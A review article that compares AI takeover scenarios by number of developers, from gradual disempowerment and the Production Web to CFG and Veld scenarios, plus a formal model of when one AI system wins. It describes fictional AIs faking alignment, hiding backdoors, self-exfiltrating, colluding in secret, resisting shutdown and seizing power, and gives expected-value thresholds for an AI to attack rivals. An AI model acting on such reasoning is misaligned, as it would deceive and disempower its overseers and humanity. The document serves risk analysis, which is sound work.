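Neither part needs many competing firms to begin. A single company or government that trained its systems on measurable targets would have the same problem, because the targets cause it. Christiano says that influence-seeking can arise in one computer or across a whole economy. He adds that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world".

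In the slow part, competition makes the process hard to stop. Some states try to slow it and rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In the sudden part, the general breakdown requires many automated systems throughout society, although one developer could have built them all. Having more actors also gives influence-seekers more ways to expand.

Having many AI systems could also help prevent a loss of control. One reader of *What failure looks like* objected that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups at once and ruin everything, but don't. Another reader replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. The warlord comparison works only if AI systems, like the commanders, expect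 to do better after a breakdown than before it.

That discussion also raised the possibility that a world of many firms could end with a single AI system in power. AI-managed companies may be able to merge much more easily than human-managed ones. Some countries might forbid such mergers for safety while others allow them for the competitive advantage, until one AI system runs a whole economy and takes over. Christiano treated this as something that would worsen the risks he describes, not as a different scenario.

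Christiano thinks dangerously capable AI may arrive shortly before a period of extremely fast technological change, so the slow part, when people could still correct the course, might be brief in calendar time. He also doubts they could go back afterwards. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a collective system much more powerful than humans, in which almost all the "people" doing anything would oppose undoing the change.

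### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why the economy, culture and the state serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason is that these systems can't work without people. People easily miss how much they benefit from this dependence, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

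In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for more than a century. Firms pay people to work, and people's spending tells firms what to make. If AI systems do the work instead, wages shrink and people have less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one:

- *Relative disempowerment*: people may be richer than today, through shares or state payments, but they decide less and less. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure.
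- *Absolute disempowerment*: people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with them. If AI systems produce, spread and consume much of the culture, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable personality that called itself Sydney, and users and journalists wrote so much about it that descriptions of it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same behaviour in another company's model.

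Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can more easily ignore them. An AI-run economy could have this effect in any country if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and crowds can sometimes bring down a government. Automated security forces would weaken both of these limits on rulers, and a state with good enough AI surveillance might stop a protest before it starts.

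Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because influence between them works equally well in either direction. The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but companies can also use their money to influence the state. The tobacco industry did this for decades, shaping both policy and public attitudes. Redistribution also makes people depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them. The economic problem then becomes a political one, because the government has economic power over its citizens instead of the other way round.

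A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to firms that let AI systems decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economy may lose ground to countries that don't. Competition also limits the remedies, because if only some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

Some of the pressures to replace people with AI would exist even without competition. AI labour is cheap and easy to copy. Rulers like officials who never build a power base of their own, so AI officials could appeal to them. Lonely people may prefer a patient AI companion to no company. Workers who expect AI to take over their occupation stop training for that work, which makes their replacement more likely.

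Kulveit and colleagues do not give a probability, but they quote Critch's. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and the 10% or more he gave in 2021 was for a somewhat different event, so the two numbers don't measure a trend.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

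A common objection is that the public would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the usual means of stopping it are changing at the same time. They argue that companies profiting from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which will make them wealthier still. This explains why stopping the process would be difficult but doesn't show that it is impossible, and the paper itself says that people can still intervene.

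People might instead keep power by owning the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological growth. For example, England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost it to entrepreneurs. The analogy works less well for the owners of AI companies, because the aristocrats lost ground when wealth moved into industries that others had built, while these shareholders would own the new industry. The comparison is more worrying for people whose only assets are a house and some savings.

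Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that was truly on their side, the advisers would presumably warn them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because each one can do what its user asked while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. But they also recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, so the disagreement may be about who would have one, and whether it could do more than help its user keep up with other people's delegates.

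The most detailed published criticism is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down society until a shock makes it collapse. In both, he argues, people are little more than onlookers. Historically, disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

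Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes, boycotts and protests mainly to explain why these would stop being effective. That leaves out the earlier period, when workers have a grievance and still have bargaining power. Jedlička's historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the factories stayed.

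He also objects that the scenarios assume much the same rollout everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so the effects should differ from place to place. Competition between states partly answers this objection, because it puts countries that hold back at a disadvantage. But if countries automated even a few years apart, people in the later ones could see what happened to the first, which would weaken the argument that nobody would recognise the problem in time.

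Jedlička's scenario is no more reassuring. He expects conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost theirs, possibly well before AI systems are powerful enough to run an economy. He thinks people's expectations about AI might do more damage than AI itself. The process then stops being gradual, and its direction depends on politics.

### If all the firms were one

Writers don't always say which sense of *multipolar* a gradual scenario needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as multi-agent because no single agent causes it in a single event. This classification implies that many AI systems are involved, but leaves open whether they must belong to competing firms.

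One way to find out is to repeat the steps while imagining that a single company owns every firm in these stories. The table below gives the likely result for each step.

| Step | With one company instead of many |
|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI systems | Continues, because the company keeps the savings, but it has no need to hurry |
| Boards stop checking their automated executives | Loses its main cause, because no rival is moving faster |
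| Firms devoted to production crowd out the others | Stops between firms, but could continue between divisions of the company |
| Countries relax their rules to attract automated firms | Continues as long as countries compete for the company's investment |
| AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people want | Continues, and customers have no other company to turn to |
| Training produces influence-seeking systems | Continues, because it depends on how the company trains its systems |
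| Culture adapts to AI systems | Continues, because ideas compete with one another whoever owns the platforms |
| Governments stop depending on citizens' taxes and labour | Continues, and the government depends on one enormous taxpayer instead |

Most of the steps in these scenarios would still happen if the firms merged into one, including nearly everything in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People would still lose their wages, and governments would still lose their reason to listen to workers. A monopoly might make this worse. A state that lived on the taxes of one AI company would, much like an oil state, depend on one source of income and the few people who control it. The company could also lobby for one set of policies, whereas competing firms sometimes want opposite things from a government.

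Removing competition most weakens the step in Critch's scenario where directors stop checking their automated chief executive because competitors have stopped checking theirs. The directors of a monopoly could keep holding board meetings and accept slower growth. They might still become careless as the system proved useful, even without a rival. But if they noticed the danger, they could stop without having to persuade many other boards to do the same.

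Competition therefore seems to matter most for whether the owners lose control, since the rest of the population can lose its influence even without competition. If a monopoly's systems were obedient, a small group of directors would have enormous power over everyone else, but they would still control the AI. The gradual scenarios end with no human in charge only if the owners lose control too, either because competition pushes them into giving up oversight or because their AI systems are misaligned in the first place.

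Merging one country's firms would not remove all of this competition either. A national monopoly would face the same pressure from abroad as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and its government might forbid it to slow down. Removing competition from the Production Web entirely would require a worldwide merger or an agreement between governments on limits.

### Where each story puts the loss of control

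In the Production Web, people lose control as directors at thousands of firms give up oversight one decision at a time, and no single firm is decisive. For this reason Critch wants to ease competitive pressure and find better ways for firms to cooperate, in addition to making each system safer. Shah's point still applies, however, because directors would lose much less by giving up oversight if the systems were aligned well enough to serve their owners' interests without constant supervision.

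In the slow part of *What failure looks like*, people lose control wherever an institution's measure of success stops matching its purpose, rather than through a single wrong decision. This may happen in a police force years before it happens in a bank. In the sudden part, the loss becomes visible during a crisis, when many automated systems fail together. But it happened earlier, when training produced systems that were only waiting for such an opportunity. If takeoff is fast, this could all happen inside one laboratory, as in the unipolar scenarios.

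In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose control even earlier, when firms and governments no longer need them. This loss happens outside the AI systems. Each system might still be doing exactly what its operator asked, and its operator might still be able to switch it off.

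## Studies that change the number of projects and compare the outcomes

*AI 2027* and the Production Web differ in much more than the number of developers. In *AI 2027* an AI system plots against its makers, while the firms in the Production Web only respond to their markets. Comparing their endings therefore doesn't show how much the number of developers matters. A better test would change only that number. Two groups have come fairly close to this, though each also changed other things.

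### Five scenarios with two endings each

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures, each with two endings. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the scenarios vary in two main ways. AI progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual, because progress levels off into narrower systems. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several competitors.

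The Centre for Future Generations chose the scenarios by narrowing 25 factors down to nine and turning each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 experts.

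Özcan and colleagues place the scenarios only roughly on the two scales. The table therefore shows speed as the yearly growth in computing power used for the largest training run. This growth slows over time in every scenario. FrontierAI is a fictional company.

| Scenario | Growth at first | Developers at the front | Where people lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | 2.5 times | FrontierAI, which an open-weight company matches within four months | Nowhere, though hackers misuse open-weight models in one ending |
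| Big AI | 3 times | Three US companies with about 85% of the world market | Nowhere, though the companies can defy governments in one ending |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | FrontierAI and two other leading US companies, with China also competing | Briefly, when one of FrontierAI's systems escapes |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | One US state-backed project and one Chinese project | Partly, in military command systems, in the war ending |
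| Take-off | 3.5 times | One US and one Chinese company, then others | Worldwide and permanently in one ending, starting inside the two leading companies |

The escape in Diplomacy is small. FrontierAI's system, Nova, hides backdoors in the company's computers while helping engineers improve security. The backdoors stay unused until the company has millions of customers and starts running Nova on less secure servers that belong to other firms. When a user presses Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency, it uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers. The copies make about $140,000 from scams and thefts before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut them down. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, this is a deviation. The escape starts inside one developer, but it succeeds because that developer expands quickly to meet demand.

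The Take-off scenario is much worse. In late 2027 a few employees at FrontierAI suspect that its systems only pretend to be aligned, because their answers are too perfect. Executives dismiss the concern. By the summer of 2028 AI systems do nearly all the research at both FrontierAI and its Chinese competitor, UnboundAI. The companies then release their systems, and by 2030 AI runs entire organisations while people approve its recommendations.

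In the ending called Loss of Control, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours in early 2032. Most of the advanced AI systems are misaligned, but in different ways. They have negotiated in secret for months because each fears that an open conflict would destroy it. They agree to build one successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. A few of them care about people, so Descendent sets aside a network of safe zones about the size of North America for humans, who may not leave them. By 2196 only 220 million people remain.

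Here, having many AI systems doesn't keep any humans in charge, but it makes the outcome something like an average of the systems' goals. A single system might have left people no land if it cared nothing for them, or more than they got if it cared a lot.

The other ending of Take-off has the same developers and the same history until 2030. People feel less and less in control, and the AI systems no longer act only in human interests, but humanity becomes healthier, safer and richer. The endings differ in whether the systems were secretly planning to take over, so the number of companies can't explain the different outcomes.

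### Centralised and decentralised development at similar speeds

In the two slower scenarios, centralisation mostly changes which people misuse AI. Decentralised development in the Plateau allows a research collective to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Hackers then use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and nobody can recall it. In Big AI, the three dominant companies threaten to withdraw their services from the European Union and several US states unless lawmakers there weaken proposed rules. Elections continue, but governments avoid laws that might provoke the companies.

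Diplomacy and Arms Race have the same initial growth in computing power, so they are the closest match among the faster scenarios. In Arms Race, the US President secretly combines the work of the three leading companies, and only 200 people know. China responds by merging its own companies' efforts and stealing American models. Safety becomes a minor concern, and China eventually invades or blockades Taiwan. In the invasion ending, automated systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds. People still make some of the biggest decisions, such as whether to bomb data centres.

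The companies in Diplomacy remain separate, and outsiders learn much more than in Arms Race. One company publishes research on its own models' attempts to gain power, FrontierAI discloses Nova's escape, and another company, EthosAI, later asks governments to ban models above a certain capability. This suggests that centralising development could make danger harder to see. But the number of projects isn't the only difference between the scenarios. An international agreement limits public releases in Diplomacy, while Arms Race has no such agreement until after the blockade.

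Some of the results also follow from how the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios:

- It left out futures in which alignment is unsolved but AI doesn't automate AI research, because it considered misalignment less serious there. This largely explains why nobody loses control of AI in the slower scenarios. Yet the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require misaligned systems, and in one ending of Big AI, AI does 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029.
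- It left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It didn't consider these unlikely, only less useful to policymakers. This makes decentralised development look more dangerous than it might be.
- It included a one-year lead among the nine questions, but none of the final stories gives a single developer a year's lead over all the others. The "centralised" cases have three companies or two state projects in front.

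The study is therefore more useful for comparing a few large developers with many than for comparing one with several. After Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, the team responded by rewriting an ending of Take-off to include a wider range of developers.

### Three AI systems instead of two

Steven Veld's AI Futures Project scenario, published in January 2026, replaces the one dominant American company in *AI 2027* with three that start 2027 a month apart. The comparison is more direct because both scenarios cover the same years and have the same fast takeoff.

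| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Initial lead over other US companies | Three to nine months | One month |
| AI systems that make the final deal | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Alliance | DeepCent-2 offers to betray China to Safer-4 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 join forces against the United States |
| Misaligned systems' share of space | Less than half | Three quarters |
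| Humans in power at the end | A world government that America controls | A world government that America leads |

The alliance in Veld's scenario begins when Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent gives a copy to its own system to study. Both systems are misaligned, and neither could beat the United States alone. Each would like to use the other and betray it later. To guard against betrayal, they spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout DeepCent's operations, which makes them depend on each other. Agent-4 also helps improve the Chinese system, which becomes Deep-2.

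By December 2027 the two systems control weapons in several countries and have helped terrorists begin to make dangerous viruses. They still estimate their chance of taking over at 10%, and that chance will shrink as the United States uses its greater computing power to improve Elara-3, the aligned system. They encourage hostile governments to threaten the United States, and Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. When the United States retaliates without escalating further, the two systems offer Elara-3 a deal.

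Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but the deal still gives them three quarters of space, leaving humans Earth and the remaining quarter. Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. People have permanently lost control of two of the three systems, which fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, though the third still reports to the White House. Most people never learn about the deal, including China's leaders, whom Deep-2 eventually betrays.

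None of the parties can trust the others to keep the deal. At first, inspectors enforce a public treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The three systems then design Consensus-1, a new system that enforces the treaty and, secretly, their own agreement. It runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028. As in Take-off, several competing systems hand power to one they designed together.

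Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending. He first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries' interests, but both ran into problems. He admits that he took the idea from *AI 2027* and doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real or a lack of imagination. Take-off isn't an independent confirmation either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and one of the centre's researchers, Daan Juijn, commented on both *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario.

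### What the extra companies change

Veld expects close competition to lead to earlier releases, which would warn the public and the government and so reduce the risks of both losing control and concentrating power. The hospital deaths in his story have this effect. The company responsible raises the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 4% to 9%, and after the final merger the share is 20%. It is uncertain whether a real accident would have so much influence. One reader of the scenario argued that people would forget four deaths within days.

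More companies also produce a greater variety of AI systems, some aligned and some not, and Veld lists advantages for each kind. An aligned system doesn't need to maintain a false story, and people who recognise it is aligned can give it their computing power. A misaligned system can break laws without asking permission and can exploit any field where attacking is easier than defending. Agent-4, for example, secretly helps criminals so that governments will want its help in fighting crime. In Veld's scenario, America's advantage in computing power partly offsets these advantages, but he thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have taken over if they had had more time.

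Veld's scenario has three close companies instead of one dominant one, but its Agent-4 also resists being shut down. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four stories, one for each combination, and only two exist. In the missing story where one company dominates and Agent-4 resists, no Elara-3 would be ready to replace it. The President might then hesitate longer to shut Agent-4 down, and people would be in a worse position to bargain. If so, the extra companies help humans more than comparing the endings suggests, even though humans end up with a smaller share of space in Veld's scenario.

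### The tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis by playing governments, companies and other groups. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for *AI 2027*, more than a dozen such exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the scenario. The group has developed and run more than 30 versions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. An exercise takes four hours and works with 8 to 14 people.

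The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human. China has stolen the system's parameters and can run its own copy, and research in both countries is speeding up. The organisers start there because they consider it the last moment in *AI 2027* that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme measures.

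Most games end with superintelligence, but other outcomes vary widely. Some governments do almost nothing and leave power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war.

Since the starting position includes a stolen model and a close Chinese competitor, these games mostly show what people might do with a narrow lead. They say much less about a world in which one company is a year ahead. The players' roles also matter. One person who has played two versions described very different results:

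- A cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily.
- A cautious and competent Chinese government tried to obtain a pause while the Americans behaved much as people expect them to, and the AI systems won easily.

China had less computing power and fewer allies, so it could offer the United States little in return for stopping. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate. Both versions had cautious governments, but caution helped far more when the leading country was the cautious one. Two games can't establish this as a general rule, especially because the person playing the AI systems draws the systems' goals from a range that includes aligned and misaligned ones.

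Even in a game with several companies, most of the AI power belonged to a few groups. Copies of one company's system made up 20% of all AI systems at first and slightly more than half at one point. A critic expected thousands or millions of AI systems with different goals, because copies with identical parameters can receive different instructions. One of the game's defenders replied that the game did include many such groups, but that the five largest had around 90% of the world's computing power. He therefore thought it reasonable to treat the world as having between one and four AI factions, plus many minor ones. The number of actors in the game thus depends on whether copies of a model act together, and the players and organisers have to make an assumption about that.

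### How likely researchers think the scenarios are

Scenarios and games can show which assumptions lead to a particular result. For instance, changing who controls the leading American system can change whether a bargain is possible. But scenarios and games can't show how likely either result is. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios and decided not to. Veld thinks the deal in his story could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because that version was easier to work out.

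Surveys can measure judgments of likelihood directly, but few cover specific scenarios. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future, and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Their answers therefore don't estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

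The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* included a scenario called "Superintelligence", in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. This scenario combines an assumption about the number of systems with assumptions about their goals and speed. Someone who expected several systems to take over together, as in Veld's scenario, would have had to choose a different option. The survey is also five years old and predates ChatGPT, so it can't reflect what researchers have learned from the current competition between developers.

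More recent work is less precise. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), AI safety experts most often described a takeover by misaligned AI. Some rejected the assumptions behind this story, and some worried more about instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. How often experts mention a story is a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

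*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) notes that data are lacking on which scenarios AI experts find most plausible. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its survey found that many skilled machine-learning researchers know little about the basic concepts of AI safety, so asking more of them to choose between scenarios might produce answers that depend on how the question is worded.

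In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the total risk instead. Their median probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers invited people who already worked on these risks, so a high estimate is unsurprising. Forty-three of the respondents wanted the field to devote more effort to the danger of people using AI to seize power, while on average respondents slightly favoured devoting less effort to takeovers by misaligned AI. These preferences concern where extra work would help most, so they don't mean that respondents considered a takeover by AI less likely. The 25% estimate also covers every route to catastrophe, whether it involves one AI system, many competing ones, or no AI.

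## Models of when a lead lets one AI system take over

Scenario writers have to decide how far ahead the leading project is and what that lead would let an AI system do. *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario both rely on their writers' judgement about this. A formal model makes it possible to calculate, under stated assumptions, how long the lead would have to be for an AI system to take over.

### Bostrom's argument

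In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the front project's lead with the length of the takeoff. If projects are several months apart and a takeoff lasts a few days or weeks, the front project finishes its takeoff before the next one starts, and its system meets no opponent of comparable strength. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others. He thought either result was possible for takeoffs of intermediate length.

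A lead shorter than the takeoff can also be enough if progress is slow at first and fast later. In Bostrom's example, each project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The first nine months bring it to a *crossover point*, after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement, and the rest takes three months. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. Its nearest competitor, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

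This argument shows how a lead in time becomes a lead in ability, but it leaves out how long a superior system would need to overpower the others and how long they would need to protect themselves.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein added both in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that at least one AI system exists that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Such a system has a reason to disable any other that could grow strong enough to obstruct it, and later systems have a reason to prepare for this. The Lag-Attack-Defense model reduces the conflict to four lengths of time:

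- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It may end well before the system is superintelligent, so this is a narrower meaning of takeoff than Bostrom's.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers an opponent without a defence.
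- *Defence time* (DT) is how long a system needs, after its takeoff, to put up a defence that will stop such attacks.
- *Lag time* (LT) is the gap between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.

Count from the day the first system begins its takeoff. Its attack can come no earlier than TT + AT. The second system begins after LT, so its defence can be ready no earlier than LT + TT + DT. The first system wins if its attack comes before the defence:

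TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the condition for a single winner is

**AT < LT + DT**

For example, suppose that takeoff lasts 100 days, an attack takes 40, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 30. The attack comes on day 140 and the defence would be ready on day 150, so the leader wins by ten days. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days instead, both dates are 900 days later and the leader still wins by ten days.

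Because the defender starts late, both systems survive only if defence is faster than attack by more than the lag. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however small its lead. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins even against a system that could defend itself instantly.

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion because in his argument the leader wins by being much stronger. Strength has no direct role in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, where a finished defence holds against any attacker and an attack on an undefended system always succeeds. The model's result therefore does not depend on whether progress during takeoff is steady or explosive.

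Takeoff matters again if either of two assumptions is false. The first is that takeoff lasts equally long for all systems. A project that spends extra months making its system safe has a longer takeoff, and if that project is in front, its lead shrinks by the same number of months. The second is that outcomes are certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest instead using a formula from the economics of conflict, in which the chance of winning depends on the resources each side can commit. In the simplest version, a leader with resources C1 facing an opponent with C2 wins with probability C1 / (C1 + C2).

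If the lag is six months and each system's resources double every month, the leader has 64 times as much as its opponent and wins 98% of the time. With the same lag but resources doubling only once a year, it has 1.4 times as much and wins 59% of the time. Under this version of the model, a faster takeoff favours the leader, as Bostrom argued.

### Working out the odds

Nobody knows the real attack, defence and lag times (AT, DT and LT). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show two ways to work with guesses. The rougher way is to give a probability to each possible order of the three times. In their example, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might put 92% on the orders in which either the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. The leader wins in all of those, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. In the other 8% of cases, the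 attack time is the longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time.

It is more precise to treat each time as a normally distributed random variable. If the three are independent, the leader's margin, LT + DT − AT, is also normally distributed. Its mean is the sum of the first two means minus the third, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three variances. The chance of a single winner is the chance that this margin is positive.

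The table applies the method to three cases, using illustrative inputs rather than estimates. Times are in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Case | AT | DT | LT | Margin | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month lead | 60 (20) | 30 (10) | 60 (20) | 30 (30) | 84% |
| One-week lead | 60 (20) | 30 (10) | 7 (5) | −23 (23) | 16% |
| One-week lead, systems ten times faster | 6 (2) | 3 (1) | 7 (5) | 4 (5.5) | 77% |

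The first two cases differ only in the length of the lead. With a two-month lead, the leader usually attacks before the second system is ready. With a one-week lead, the defence is usually ready first, because it takes half as long to prepare as the attack.

In the last case, the lead is still a week, but both systems plan and act ten times faster. The lead is then longer than the average attack time, so the leader will probably win. Takeoff time cancels out of the model, but the systems' speed after takeoff still matters, because greater speed shortens attacks and defences without shortening the lag between projects. This is probably the best way to reconcile the model with Bostrom's intuition. It assumes that an attack consists mostly of thinking and computer work. If the attacker has to build factories or robots, thinking ten times faster won't make the attack ten times faster.

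The percentages are rough for other reasons too. A normal distribution allows negative times, and in the one-week case it gives about an 8% chance of a negative lag. The three times are also probably not independent, since a system that attacks quickly likely belongs to a generation that also defends quickly. If attack and defence times have a correlation of 0.5, the first two results become 87% and 10%.

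Whether an attack takes longer than a defence matters most when the lag is short. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on evidence from cybersecurity, where they find that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If software has 100 security flaws and each side has the resources to find one, the defender fixes the flaw it finds, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found a different one. The advantage may pass to the defender once it can find and fix nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, though they acknowledge that some researchers doubt the claim about cybersecurity.

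The lag between leading projects depends partly on how many projects there are, because additional projects fill in the gaps. It also depends on whether AI improves smoothly or in unpredictable jumps, since a jump could put one project far ahead of close competitors.

### When the systems can choose

In the basic model, the first system always attacks and the second always defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system choose the action with the highest expected value, given its goals and its beliefs about the three times. Let V be the value to the leader of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and N the value of leaving the other system alone. If the leader thinks an attack would succeed with probability p, it attacks when

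p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

which is the same as

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100, not attacking at 20 and a failed attack at 10. It then attacks whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 11%. If failure would mean lost trade or retaliation, and so had a value of −100, the leader would need a chance above 60%. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that making failure worse for the attacker may be more feasible than trying to change how long attacks and defences take. They also suggest designing systems whose goals can be fully satisfied, because such systems would gain less from total victory.

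The second system's choice is simpler, because it loses everything if the leader attacks and it has not defended itself. Even a small chance of finishing a defence in time therefore justifies the effort. The general prediction is that leaders attack and followers defend, unless a failed attack would leave the leader much worse off.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let either system attack. The second system starts late, so its attack succeeds only if LT + AT < DT. With the illustrative numbers above, it has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the two-month lag and 5% with the one-week lag. A system that spends its time preparing an attack is also defenceless if the leader attacks first. A system that knows it is behind will therefore almost always defend.

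If neither system knows which of them is ahead, each has less chance of success than a system that knows it is ahead. With a two-month lag, an attack has an 84% chance of success if the attacker is ahead and almost none if it is behind, so a system that thinks both are equally likely has about a 42% chance. It also has more reason to fear an attack, which makes defence more attractive. Secrecy between companies might therefore make an attack less likely, although in *AI 2027* the same secrecy keeps the public from learning about the danger.

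More systems also make a single winner less likely. The leader has to beat every opponent, so AT < LT + DT must hold for each of them, and dividing its resources between several attacks slows each one. If the leader had an independent 84% chance against each opponent, it would have a 60% chance of beating all of three opponents and a 42% chance of beating all of five. In reality the outcomes would be correlated, because a leader that is fast against one opponent is likely to be fast against the others, so its chance of beating them all would be somewhat higher.

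None of these versions allows bargaining, which is how the AI systems settle their differences in both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational opponents may fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. A follower gains nothing by making concessions to a leader who can take them and attack anyway. Consensus-1, the jointly designed system that enforces the bargains in the scenarios, is meant to solve this problem. If AI systems can build something like it, the Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out the important possibility that a single system ends up in charge without anyone winning a fight.

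### A single winner and a loss of human control

The model estimates only the probability of a single winner among AI systems, which is a separate event from humans losing control. The estimate assumes that a power-seeking system already exists and is acting autonomously. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of that, and an 84% chance of a single winner if it happens, should put the overall chance of a single winner at 8.4%.

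The number of surviving systems doesn't determine whether people are still in charge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect several systems to be safer for humanity than one, but the timing model neither supports nor refutes that claim.

They also advise against treating humans as the defender in the model. Humans have no takeoff, so it is unclear what their lag behind an AI system would mean. The model's idea of attack and defence comes from cybersecurity, where one successful attack might disable an AI system completely. Disempowering humanity would probably be much more like a conventional war.

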